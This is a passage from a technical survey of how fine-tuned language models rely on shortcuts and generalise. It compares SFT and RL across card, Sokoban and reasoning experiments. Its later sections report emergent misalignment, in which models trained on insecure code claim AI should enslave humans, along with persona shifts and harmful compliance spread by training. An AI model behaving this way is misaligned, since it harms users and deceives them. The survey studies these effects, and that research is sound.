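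Training time accounts for much of the benefit of higher rank. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, for the smallest model on film reviews with many dates.

| LoRA rank | After 500 steps | After 5,000 steps | After 30,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.14 | 6.95 | 5.27 |
| 16 | 8.26 | 5.07 | 4.46 |
| 32 | 7.71 | 4.72 | 4.50 |
| 64 | 6.97 | 4.26 | 4.34 |

After 5,000 steps, rank 1 had about the same gap as rank 64 after 500, and by 30,000 steps the ranks differed by less than a point. The rank 1 model may not have had time to learn the sentiment of the reviews in the shorter run. Longer training didn't close the remaining gap of 4 to 5 points.

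The gap is also an imperfect measure of reliance. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a gap of under 1 point at every rank, but a date can't help much when a model already classifies most reviews correctly. The model might still give the wrong answer when a date appears in a review from the wrong class. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, had a gap of 12.3 points, so size alone didn't remove the effect.

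Rank may matter less for cues that occur naturally. Sun and Troitskii fine-tuned a small Qwen model to detect toxic comments in a dataset where toxicity is associated with mentions of certain identity groups. Raising the rank from 16 to 256 barely changed the model's reliance on that association.

### How many counterexamples are enough

Tu and colleagues provided early evidence that a very small share of counterexamples can help. They counted 727 MultiNLI examples, under 0.2% of the training data, in which the second sentence reuses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it. McCoy and colleagues counted 261, probably because they matched the words more strictly. With 20 passes over the data instead of the usual three or four, BERT reached 62.5% on HANS, and a large RoBERTa model reached 77.1%.

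To check whether counterexamples caused these gains, they took the examples whose second sentence doesn't follow from the first and removed those where the two sentences shared the most words. With 6.4% of the data removed, most pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples had no such effect. They removed far more than the 727 examples with complete overlap, so examples with partial overlap probably helped too.

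A similar share of counterexamples helped much less on another task. Quora Question Pairs, a dataset for recognising questions with the same meaning, contains 247 pairs that use exactly the same words but differ in meaning. On PAWS, a test made of such pairs, BERT scored 36.1% after long fine-tuning and RoBERTa-large scored 39.5%, both worse than guessing. The PAWS sentences are longer and more complex than those in HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained models on 11,990 examples from each test, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. The number of counterexamples a model needs therefore depends on how hard the intended feature is to learn.

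Models newer than BERT and RoBERTa can learn a shortcut even when a much larger share of the training examples, 5%, contradict it. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, fine-tuned six models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies. One gender made up 95% of the training examples for one occupation and 5% for the other. They then reversed these proportions in the test data and measured the chance that a model would rate a random attorney as more likely to be an attorney than a random paralegal, where guessing gives 0.5. The average was between 0.27 and 0.38, depending on the training method, compared with 0.76 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on balanced data gave about 0.94, so the models could learn the task.

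In a second task, the models judged mathematics solutions that came with a user's opinion of whether the solution was correct. They scored 0.06 to 0.08 on the reversed test after fine-tuning, but they had already scored 0.11 before it, so most of their reliance on the user's opinion came from earlier training.

### Longer training, more data and larger models

More training reduces a model's reliance on a shortcut only if the model still makes errors on the training data and can correct them by learning the intended feature. BERT met both conditions on MultiNLI. Its score on the ordinary test levelled off after about three passes over the data, but its HANS score kept rising until about the tenth. Its error on the training examples that contradict the shortcut took more than 15 passes to approach zero. Stopping early, a standard precaution against overfitting, would have left the model more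 reliant on the shortcut.

A model can also correct its training errors by memorising the counterexamples. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traced this to a small set of neurons that greatly affected accuracy on the training counterexamples but had little effect on ordinary examples. The networks got the training counterexamples right but did poorly on new ones. Further training can't help once the training error is gone, so varied counterexamples are more useful than repeated ones.

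More capacity can help a model stop relying on a shortcut cue. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained very small transformers to classify the sum of five numbers as odd or even. The cue was whether the largest number was odd or even. They trained each model 30 times from different random starting points, for up to 15,000 passes over the data. The table shows how often a model reached 100% accuracy, at some point in training, on a test where the cue was reversed.

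| Model | 50% counterexamples | 30% counterexamples | 10% counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two attention heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one attention head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two attention heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

With 10% counterexamples, the two-layer models first learned the cue and got nearly every counterexample wrong. Many then learned the sum rule, some after a few hundred passes and others after more than 10,000. Most one-layer models never stopped relying on the cue. In the one-layer, one-head models, the average counterexample had 8.8 times as strong a pull as the average ordinary example, but ordinary examples were nine times as numerous, so the two pulls almost cancelled and training stalled. The two-layer models had enough capacity to learn the sum rule without first giving up the cue.

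Surprisingly, the two-layer models did worst with 50% counterexamples. The cue is uninformative at that point, so these models failed to learn the sum rule rather than relying on the cue. Chou and Hoang suggest that learning the cue first removes most of the error on ordinary examples, so the counterexamples drive further learning. The same reduction in error causes gradient starvation, but here it helps because the remaining error comes from examples that contradict the cue.

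The result is too fragile to justify leaving real data unbalanced. On an easier version with smaller numbers, the larger two-layer model succeeded every time with balanced data. On a harder version with three possible labels, a one-layer model did better than any two-layer model. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs reached 100%, but 15 of them later fell back towards the shortcut.

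More training, data and capacity don't help with structural failure, in which the cue improves even a fully trained model's predictions. For example, a biography may leave the occupation uncertain. Matton and colleagues show that, if the cue and the rest of the text are independent for each label $y$, a model that fits the training data perfectly computes

$$\text{log-odds}=\text{log-odds from the content}+\log\frac{P(s\mid y=1)}{P(s\mid y=0)}.$$

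With a 95% cue, the last term adds or subtracts $\log 19$, or about 2.94. If the content of a biography makes one occupation 80% likely but the person's gender points to the other, the model gives the first occupation only a 17% chance. More data with the same imbalance leads to the same answer. The answer would change only if the content gave better evidence or the developer changed the proportions.

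Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, found a shortcut that persisted when all three changed. They fine-tuned video language models to answer multiple-choice questions about short clips, such as whether someone is covering or uncovering an object. To prevent shortcuts, they first removed every question the untuned model answered correctly three times in a row without the video. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on this dataset and on Perception Test, which has different videos and questions.

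| Test | Model | With video | Without video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | Untuned | 49.1% | 19.3% |
| Same dataset | Fine-tuned | 89.6% | 49.8% |
| Perception Test | Untuned | 61.1% | 21.3% |
| Perception Test | Fine-tuned | 61.1% | 38.3% |

The fine-tuned model could answer half of the questions in the original dataset from the text alone. This ability appeared in the first pass over the data and persisted in later ones. It was already substantial with 1,000 training questions and grew as the number increased to 57,000. All seven models tested, with up to 32 billion parameters, gained at least 20 percentage points without the video.

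Shin and colleagues didn't identify the cue, but they suspect regularities in the wording of the answer options. Changing the order of the options in every pass made almost no difference, so the position of the right answer wasn't the cause. Their filter had removed the questions the untuned model could answer from text, but fine-tuning taught the model to use patterns it had previously missed. If those patterns run through the whole dataset, a larger sample gives the model more chances to learn them.

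Accuracy without video, like other partial-input baselines, doesn't show what the model relies on when it has the full input. On the original dataset, the benefit of seeing the video rose from 29.8 to 39.8 points. On Perception Test, it fell from 39.8 to 22.8, which suggests that the model had come to rely partly on the shortcut instead of the video. The filter somewhat exaggerates the rise in accuracy without video, because it left questions on which the untuned model did worse than chance, and part of any later rise is only a return to chance. That can't explain the 49.8% on the original dataset, but it may explain much of the rise to 38.3% on Perception Test.

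## What a model does with parts of the prompt that never change in training

When an instruction appears in every training prompt, no example shows what the model should do if that instruction changes. Cues such as planted dates and shared words do vary between examples, so some examples can contradict a shortcut based on them.

Suppose every training prompt for a puzzle names the four moves *up*, *down*, *left* and *right*. Once the model has determined that a box must go up, it can read the move's name from the prompt or write *up* from memory. Both methods produce the same word in every training example, so training doesn't reward the model for reading the name from the prompt. If a later prompt uses *1* as the name for that move, only reading the name from the prompt produces the right answer.

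Training doesn't penalise the lookup either, so one might expect a model that already follows instructions to continue doing so. A small calculation shows how it could stop. Suppose that the lookup and the habit each add to the log-odds of the word they favour, with the lookup starting at 1 and the habit at 0. Suppose also that the habit grows four times as fast, as a feature of twice the size did in the linear model. Once the lookup has gained $g$, the log-odds are

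$$\text{right word, training prompt: }(1+g)+4g=1+5g,$$

$$\text{new name over old name, changed prompt: }(1+g)-4g=1-3g.$$

On changed prompts, the model at first gives the new name a higher probability than the old one. The two names become equally likely at $g=1/3$, when the model gives the right word a probability of about 93.5% on training prompts. Further training raises that probability, but the model now writes the old name on changed prompts. Although the lookup has strengthened throughout training, the habit has become stronger than the lookup.

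### The claim that SFT memorises and reinforcement learning generalises

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) attributed failures of this kind to SFT itself. One of their two tasks was a card game in which the model combines the values of four playing cards to make 24, using each card once. The prompt gives the values of the jack, queen and king. In training, they all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, for example, $10\times3-6\times1$ works under the training rule but not under the test rule, where one solution is $(13-1)\times6\div3$.

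The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model gave its turns as compass directions in training and as *left*, *right* and so on in the test. Both tasks had a text version and a version with images.

Chu and colleagues first used SFT to train an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to answer in a usable format. They then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning (RL), using the same amount of computing for both. In RL, a program checked each answer, and the model could try again after an error. The table shows the share of games solved, or of navigation steps chosen correctly, under the changed rules.

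| Task | Starting point | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

RL raised every score, though by only about 3 points in the card game, and SFT lowered every score. The pattern was the same when the rules stayed fixed and the pictures changed. After training on black suits only, the model's success with red suits rose from 23.6% to 41.2% under RL and fell to 13.7% under SFT.

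Chu and colleagues considered whether narrow data was the cause. They ran SFT on more varied examples of the card game, whose prompts included earlier mistakes and the checker's feedback, and the model still did worse under the new rule. They concluded that the cause was SFT itself rather than the data. But the card rule was the same in all of these examples, and that may have been the problem. To test this, they would have had to vary the values of the jack, queen and king during training.

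The card test also changes two things at once. Every test hand contains a jack, queen or king, so the model must both follow a new rule and calculate with numbers above 10, which did not appear in training. A low score doesn't show which of the two the model failed at.

### Frozen prompts and the fake environment

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) separated the two changes in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They kept the card game but added tests in which the jack, queen and king all count as 5 or all count as 7, so the rule is new but the numbers are familiar. Their second task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. The training prompts used the words *up*, *down*, *left* and *right* for the moves. The test prompts replaced these words with numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols, such as \* for up and M for right, without making the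 puzzles harder.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on correct answers without reasoning, using 3,981 Sokoban positions and 10,000 card hands, reproduced the failure that Chu and colleagues had found. Success under new instructions typically rose briefly, then fell to almost zero, while success under the training instructions stayed high. Only Qwen in the card game kept some success under the new instructions.

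A wrong answer could mean the model can't solve the puzzle or has ignored the instruction. To tell these apart, Lin and colleagues measured how often answers were valid, whether or not they were correct. When the prompt numbers the moves from 1 to 4, any of those numbers is a valid answer. In the card game, a valid answer gives the jack, queen and king their new values and forms a legal equation. Validity was high early in training and then dropped quickly, again except for Qwen in the card game, where it stayed moderate. The models could therefore follow the new instructions early in fine-tuning, as in the calculation above.

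Low validity doesn't show whether the model can solve the puzzle, so Lin and colleagues tested this with a "fake environment", which shows the model the new instructions but scores its answers by the old ones. If the prompt calls the upward move *1*, the scoring program accepts only *up*. A model that follows the prompt should fail completely, while one that ignores the new instructions but can solve the puzzle should do about as well as on ordinary training prompts.

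Three of the four models did almost as well in the fake environment as under the training instructions. Llama, for instance, solved 92% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles and 90% of the fake ones. It could still find the right moves but used their old names.

In the card game, by contrast, Qwen solved 61% of hands under the training rule, about a quarter under the new rules and 1% in the fake environment. It did much worse under the new rules without falling back on the old card values, so the frozen prompt doesn't explain this case well.

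### Varying the instructions in training

If an unvarying instruction causes the failure, varying it should help. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues named the four moves with random words and stated in the prompt what each word meant. A model that habitually writes *up* then fails, because the right word changes between examples, and it can only succeed consistently by checking the prompt. In the card game, they trained with several rules for the face cards, such as counting the jack, queen and king all as 8, or as 7, 8 and 9 respectively.

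| Model and task | Instructions in training | Success under training instructions | Success under new instructions | Success in fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sokoban | Fixed | 98% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 93% |
| Qwen, Sokoban | Varied | 91% | 92%, 89%, 84% | 0% |
| Llama, Sokoban | Fixed | 92% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 90% |
| Llama, Sokoban | Varied | 91% | 89%, 91%, 85% | 0% |
| Qwen, cards | Fixed | 61% | 23%, 25% | 1% |
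| Qwen, cards | Varied | 78% | 71%, 70% | 0% |
| Llama, cards | Fixed | 71% | 0%, 0% | 68% |
| Llama, cards | Varied | 82% | 64%, 72% | 0% |

The three Sokoban figures are for letters, numbers and symbols, and the two card figures are for values of 5 and 7. When the training instructions were varied, success under new instructions rose nearly to the level reached under the training instructions, and success in the fake environment disappeared. The method and loss were still ordinary SFT, so the earlier failure can't be inherent in SFT.

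The percentages are probably somewhat too high, because Lin and colleagues report the checkpoint (the saved version of the model) that had the best average score on these same tests. This favours every method in the table, but it can't account for a rise from 0% to 90%.

Keeping the model close to its original weights also helped, but it lowered performance under the instructions used in training. With a strong penalty on changes to the weights, Llama solved 48% to 67% of the Sokoban puzzles with renamed moves, but its success rate under the training instructions fell to 77%. In the card game, with the same penalty, it solved only 15% of hands under the training rule.

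### Harder puzzles and larger numbers

Varied instructions helped little with another kind of narrowness, where the training problems cover only one level of difficulty or one range of numbers. The arithmetic problems used by Shuieh and colleagues, with answers only between 1 and 5, are also narrow in this way. Lin and colleagues trained only on 6 by 6 Sokoban grids with one box, then tested on 10 by 10 grids, on two boxes, and on both together. In the card game, they tested on hands with numbers from 14 to 19, hands of five cards, and the original rule used by Chu and colleagues, with values of 11, 12 and 13.

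They also tried training on worked reasoning. To produce the SFT data, they trained another model, Qwen3-8B, on each task with RL, sampled 16 solutions per problem with written-out reasoning, and kept the correct ones. Each table cell shows Qwen's success, then Llama's.

| Test | Answers only | Answers only, varied instructions | Worked reasoning | Worked reasoning, varied instructions | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
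| Cards worth 11, 12, 13 | 6% / 0% | 7% / 6% | 86% / 86% | 89% / 89% | 80% / 76% |
| Numbers from 14 to 19 | 2% / 2% | 3% / 4% | 80% / 80% | 84% / 82% | 69% / 65% |
| Five cards | 0% / 1% | 1% / 0% | 26% / 18% | 29% / 23% | 22% / 37% |
| Larger grid | 64% / 53% | 53% / 47% | 53% / 60% | 74% / 67% | 34% / 18% |
| Two boxes | 35% / 30% | 33% / 18% | 57% / 58% | 58% / 58% | 36% / 5% |
| Larger grid, two boxes | 19% / 8% | 9% / 12% | 28% / 24% | 40% / 30% | 10% / 2% |

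The first row matters most to the original dispute. Lin and colleagues write that varied instructions resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported, but on the same card rule, varied instructions left both models at 7% or below. Varied instructions had been enough with values of 5 and 7. The models had learned to apply a stated card value, but they couldn't calculate with values above 10 until they had trained on worked reasoning. The original card test therefore combined two gaps in the training data, and varying the instructions closed only one.

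One plausible reason worked reasoning helps is that a correct final equation doesn't show how it was found. A model can learn to associate familiar sets of numbers with equations, but that helps little with a hand that includes a 17. The written reasoning shows combinations being tried and checked, and those steps also work for larger numbers. They work less well with five cards, which give many more combinations to try, and success stayed below 30%.

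Training on worked reasoning didn't fully substitute for varying the instructions. When the move names were fixed in training, Qwen trained on reasoning solved 73% of Sokoban puzzles with letters and 80% with numbers, but only 22% with symbols. Llama solved 21% to 43%, and 32% in the fake environment, so it was still often using the old names. When the training data included both reasoning and varied names, both models solved at least 95% in every case.

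The table is weaker evidence that SFT is as good as RL. The worked reasoning used for SFT came from a model that RL had trained on the same task, so SFT was passing on what RL had produced. Lin and colleagues also list no RL run with varied instructions. Their RL-trained Llama solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, so its poor results on harder ones are better evidence that training was unsuccessful than that RL generalises poorly.

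### Fixed prompts in reinforcement learning

RL doesn't reward looking up an instruction that never changes either. A program that accepts only *up* gives the same reward whether the model found the word in the prompt or wrote it out of habit. RL should therefore have some of the same trouble, and it does. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, Qwen trained by RL with fixed names solved 90% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, but 76% when letters replaced the names, 69% with numbers and 55% with symbols.

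*Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024) reports a similar loss from just rewording the prompt. After RL with a single prompt format, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded at household tasks in a text game 90% of the time with that format, but only 72% to 79% with three others. A smaller model, Flan-T5 XL, fell from 93% to between 74% and 89%.

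These losses are much smaller than the collapse to zero under SFT on answers alone. RL trains a model on answers it already tends to produce, so it may change the model less and preserve more of its ability to follow instructions. But RL can't restore an ability the model has already lost. Chu and colleagues started RL from a model that SFT had overtrained on the navigation task, which got under 1% of steps right under the changed rule. The model never recovered and kept using the training rule. This is unsurprising, since their RL also used the training rule throughout and so didn't train the model to use the rule stated in the prompt.

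### Dip and recovery in longer training

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that SFT may also appear to generalise badly because researchers stop training too early. They took a version of Qwen3-14B that had not been trained to follow instructions and fine-tuned it on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning by a larger model. They then tested it on mathematics, programming, science and following instructions. One pass over the data took 80 training steps.

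| Training steps | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Instructions (IFEval) | Average length of mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 1,100 tokens |
| 20 | 68.2% | 14.8% | 28.3% | 36.1% | 22,900 tokens |
| 80 | 91.3% | 43.3% | 49.0% | 59.6% | 6,300 tokens |
| 320 | 95.1% | 53.8% | 60.9% | 67.6% | 5,200 tokens |
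| 640 | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% | 5,300 tokens |

After 20 steps, the model did worse than before training on all four tests, including the mathematics it was training on. By the end, it did better than before on all four. The lengths of its answers suggest that it did worse at first because it had quickly learned to write at great length, but not yet to reach a conclusion. On one test of general knowledge, its answers averaged 27,200 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768, so many were probably cut off before the final answer.

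A short experiment can therefore misleadingly suggest that SFT on mathematics damages other skills. In a separate single-pass run, programming rose only to 42.2% and instruction following fell to 54.3%. With a lower learning rate, programming fell to 34.4% and instruction following to 40.5%.

Eight passes over 2,500 problems gave better results than one pass over 20,000, with 640 steps and the same small batch size in both cases. The scores were 51.7% versus 45.4% in programming and 59.9% versus 46.8% in science. But too much training did harm. With twice the usual learning rate, held constant for 16 passes, the programming score reached 51.3% after 320 steps and then fell to 30.9%.

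The recovery also depended on the data and the model. When Ren and colleagues replaced the worked reasoning with short human solutions of mixed quality to the same problems, the programming score ended at 20.4%, well below where it started. Of the four Qwen3 models they trained on the reasoning data, the smallest (1.7 billion parameters) gained little or got worse on every test. The reasoning data also made larger models comply with harmful requests more often, so training can spread an unwanted behaviour along with a skill.

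Training on a narrow set of problems can produce a broader skill. In another run, all the problems came from Countdown, an arithmetic game much like the card game, in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. After training only on worked reasoning for this game, Qwen3-14B improved in mathematics (from 77.8% to 91.5%) and programming (from 37.5% to 43.8%), though its instruction following slipped (from 64.2% to 61.3%). As with the larger card values, a method of searching and checking carried over to problems outside the training range. InternLM2.5-20B, which was weaker at reasoning to begin with, gained little in mathematics (from 53.7% to 54.5%) but more in programming (from 17.6% to 22.1%) and science (from 20.9% to 25.3%).

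Longer training doesn't solve the problem when the instructions never change, though. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, models trained on answers alone became worse at following new instructions as training went on. Nothing in the mathematics data contradicts IFEval's instructions, such as keeping to a word limit. But renamed Sokoban moves conflict with every answer in the training data, so more passes over those answers only strengthen the habit of using the original names.

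### One solution per problem

SFT data can also contain a narrow range of solutions, because developers often supply one correct answer per problem, while in RL the model produces several and learns from all of them. To measure the effect of this difference, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other sets of reasoning tasks. RL with eight answers per problem raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per problem did about as well as RL in mathematics but clearly worse on the other tasks.

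The gap between SFT and RL on the other tasks shrank as Hou and colleagues gave SFT more answers. With about 39,000 correct answers, the number RL had produced, SFT came close to RL. When they added about 98,000 incorrect answers to match RL's total as well, SFT did as well as RL. They suggest that answers with a wrong result still contain useful steps. The best dataset took 90% of its answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B, and SFT on it did better than RL.

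These results are evidence against the idea that SFT can only memorise, but they don't show that RL is unnecessary, because most of the best data came from a model trained with RL. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the difference in generalization partly to data, and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow it in models that handle images.

Some of the gap may come from how the model formatted its answers rather than how well it reasoned. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the model scored 9.2% before training and 45.7% after RL, but 1.1% after SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem. Random guessing would give about 10%, so a score of 1.1% suggests that the model often failed to give its choice in a form the scoring program recognised, perhaps because all its training answers were solutions to mathematics problems.

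Hou and colleagues had a language model label the solution methods in the additional answers to find out what those answers contributed. It identified 138 methods, a few of them common and most of them rare. Larger datasets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on these datasets used rare methods more often in the other tasks and solved more questions with them. This is suggestive, but larger datasets also differ from smaller ones in other ways.

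They also proved a result for a much simpler model, with one attention layer and a single training step. Each question has $K$ correct methods, and $p$ is a method's share of the SFT answers to that question. In the test, only one method works for each prompt. As $K$ grows, RL's error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^3$ whichever method the test requires. SFT does as well on methods with

$$p\ge\frac{1}{\log K},$$

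but if the test requires only methods with $p\le 1/K$, its average probability of a correct answer is at most one half. SFT favours the methods that are common in its data, while RL in this simple model gives every correct method the same reward and learns them all equally.

At most $\log K$ methods can meet the condition for SFT, or four out of 100, because the shares for one question can't add up to more than 1. The condition also depends on a method's share, which doesn't change on average when a developer collects more answers from the same source. The theorem therefore supports changing the mix of solutions more directly than it supports collecting more of them.

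## How far behaviour learned from narrow data spreads

Fine-tuning data often covers a single kind of request. If every training prompt asks for code, no example shows whether the behaviour in the answers should also appear in replies to other requests. A model can extend the behaviour to those requests or tie it to some feature of the training prompts, and both rules fit the data perfectly.

The two-weight model can produce both outcomes. Let a general tendency have size $a$ on every prompt, and let $n$ be 1 on coding prompts and 0 on all others. The amount of new behaviour is

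$$\hat{y}=w_g\,a+w_n\,n.$$

Training asks for an output of 1 on coding prompts, so any weights with $a\,w_g+w_n=1$ fit. Gradient descent from zero again finds the smallest such weights, and on all other prompts the output is then

$$\frac{a^2}{1+a^2}.$$

If the general tendency is half the size of the coding feature, 20% of the new behaviour spreads to other prompts. If it is twice the size, 80% does.

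### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of extension involves insecure code. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests. Each answer consisted only of code with an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding requests. It also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later model. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

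Neither secure code nor the same insecure code presented as teaching material had this effect. The affected models still usually refused openly harmful requests, so the training had not simply removed their safeguards.

The misaligned behaviour was still partly tied to the training setting. Asking for answers in a Python template raised the rate of misaligned answers in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. Betley and colleagues also trained models on number sequences that another model had written under instructions to be evil. These models were most misaligned when the test questions used the format of the training prompts.

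### Weird generalization

The behaviour that spreads need not be harmful. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the user asks for a bird species and the model gives a name used in the 19th century but not today. After three passes over the data, the model often answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. It said the United States had 38 states and described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, a model trained to name only Israeli dishes gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

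They call this weird generalization, and it isn't limited to GPT-4.1. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reproduced a related case in Qwen3-14B, which began to express German nationalism unprompted after learning to answer numbers with old German city names such as Danzig.

A similar shift can occur without any fine-tuning. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, put harmless biographical facts about Hitler into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B. With about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53. The model must therefore already have been able to adopt the persona.

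### Why the broad rule can win

Betley, Cocola and colleagues explain the bird experiment in terms of probability. They compare two rules that the model could learn, a 19th-century persona for all prompts and a 19th-century persona only for questions about birds. Given the data $D$, the odds between them are

$$\frac{P(\text{broad}\mid D)}{P(\text{narrow}\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid\text{broad})}{P(D\mid\text{narrow})}\times\frac{P(\text{broad})}{P(\text{narrow})}.$$

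Both rules predict the same old names, so the first factor on the right stays close to 1 however many bird names the developer adds. Which rule the model learns therefore depends on the second factor, which represents what the model was inclined to learn before fine-tuning. Pretraining text contains many 19th-century speakers but presumably nobody who speaks as if it were the 19th century only when asked to name a bird.

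The modern persona is different because the data is evidence against it. Suppose a 19th-century speaker gives an old name half of the time and a modern assistant does so 1% of the time. Each example then multiplies the odds in favour of the older persona by 50, and ten examples multiply them by about $10^{17}$. Fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation, and Betley, Cocola and colleagues present the argument as an after-the-fact explanation that can't yet predict what a new dataset will do.

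OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that one feature of a model's activations, which the paper associates with a toxic persona, was particularly effective at controlling emergent misalignment. Strengthening it made the model more misaligned, and suppressing it made the model less so. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes the general mechanism. If a model already contains several ways of behaving, training may change which one it expresses and leave the others intact. The paper's demonstrations are deliberately artificial, so they show only that this can happen.

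Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, tested whether the broad rule is easier to learn. They first needed a model that gave bad medical advice and behaved normally otherwise. Mixing in good advice on many other subjects didn't produce one. They succeeded only by adding a penalty during training whenever the model's predictions on other subjects moved away from those of the original model. They then compared the broad and narrow solutions in three ways:

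- **Efficiency:** for a given size of weight change, the broad solution reduced the error on the training data more.
- **Stability:** random disturbances to the broad solution raised the training error less.
- **Significance:** for a given size of weight change, the broad solution had more effect on the model's predictions on pretraining text.

The first result matches the two-weight model, in which a larger feature needs a smaller weight. But the comparison might not hold if there is a more efficient narrow solution than the one the penalty found. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis, that they haven't used the measures to predict how a model will generalise, and that they did no pretraining experiments to test their explanation.

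In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution without using a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. Among runs that had learned the training data equally well, none was clearly better aligned than the others. The experiment covered only one dataset, and the schedules may all have led to much the same solution.

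### Fine-tuning spillover

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, proved that under certain conditions some spread is unavoidable. They define fine-tuning spillover as the average squared change in a model's outputs on inputs that the developer didn't mean to affect. Their theorem applies to fine-tuning on a few examples with squared error, when the weights move so little that the outputs change almost linearly with them. In simplified form, it states that

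$$\text{spillover}\ \ge\ k\left(\frac{\gamma\,r}{\sigma}\right)^2.$$

- $r$ is the total size of the errors on the fine-tuning examples before training.
- $\sigma$ is the fastest rate at which the outputs on those examples can change as the weights move.
- $\gamma$ measures overlap. Of all the directions in which the fine-tuning examples can push the weights, take the one that affects the other inputs least; $\gamma$ is the typical change in output there per unit of movement.
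- $k$ is a positive constant.

In the two-weight model, training on a coding prompt moves the weights in the direction $(a,1)$. A unit step in that direction changes the output by $\sigma=\sqrt{a^2+1}$ on coding prompts and by $\gamma=a^2/\sqrt{a^2+1}$ on other prompts. The ratio $\gamma/\sigma$ is $a^2/(a^2+1)$, the same share as before.

Keeping the weight changes small does not necessarily prevent spillover. In the two-weight model, a penalty on large changes shortens the step without changing its direction, so it reduces the wanted and unwanted changes in the same proportion. Awasthi and colleagues found something similar in a small network with one attention layer. The penalty greatly reduced how far the weights moved, but spillover remained large where the overlap was large.

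*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) studies real language models trained to give unsafe advice on subjects such as medicine or sports. It compares the rate of unsafe answers on the training subject with the rate on another subject. When both rates are plotted on a probit scale, which turns 16%, 50% and 84% into roughly −1, 0 and 1, the points lie close to a straight line. Neither LoRA nor a penalty on large weights changed that line much. The choice of layers to train mattered more, and training only the later layers generally caused less spread than training only the early ones.

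The theorem has limits as an account of language models. These models usually train with cross-entropy and often on thousands of examples, and the guaranteed minimum spillover shrinks as the number of examples grows. Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory only on linear models and small networks. Spillover also counts every change in output, including improvements, so the theorem doesn't explain why a change would be harmful.

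### Which prompts the behaviour reaches

Even when behaviour learned in fine-tuning spreads broadly, it doesn't affect all prompts equally. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each test prompt was from the training prompts. The farther away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.731 over 12 combinations of model and data, so a developer could use these distances to estimate the spread before training.

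Awasthi and colleagues seem to find the opposite. In one experiment, spillover grew as the test inputs moved farther from the training inputs. But they measured distance between raw inputs, not activations, and increased it by making the test inputs more spread out. In a linear model, larger inputs magnify the effect of any change in the weights. The two results are compatible if spillover depends on whether the model processes two prompts in similar ways.

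Zhang and colleagues could also partly predict how aligned a model's answers would be after fine-tuning. The model's activations for a test question before fine-tuning accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. They point out that the training data must matter too, since different datasets misalign the same model on different questions.

### Behaviour tied to the training prompt

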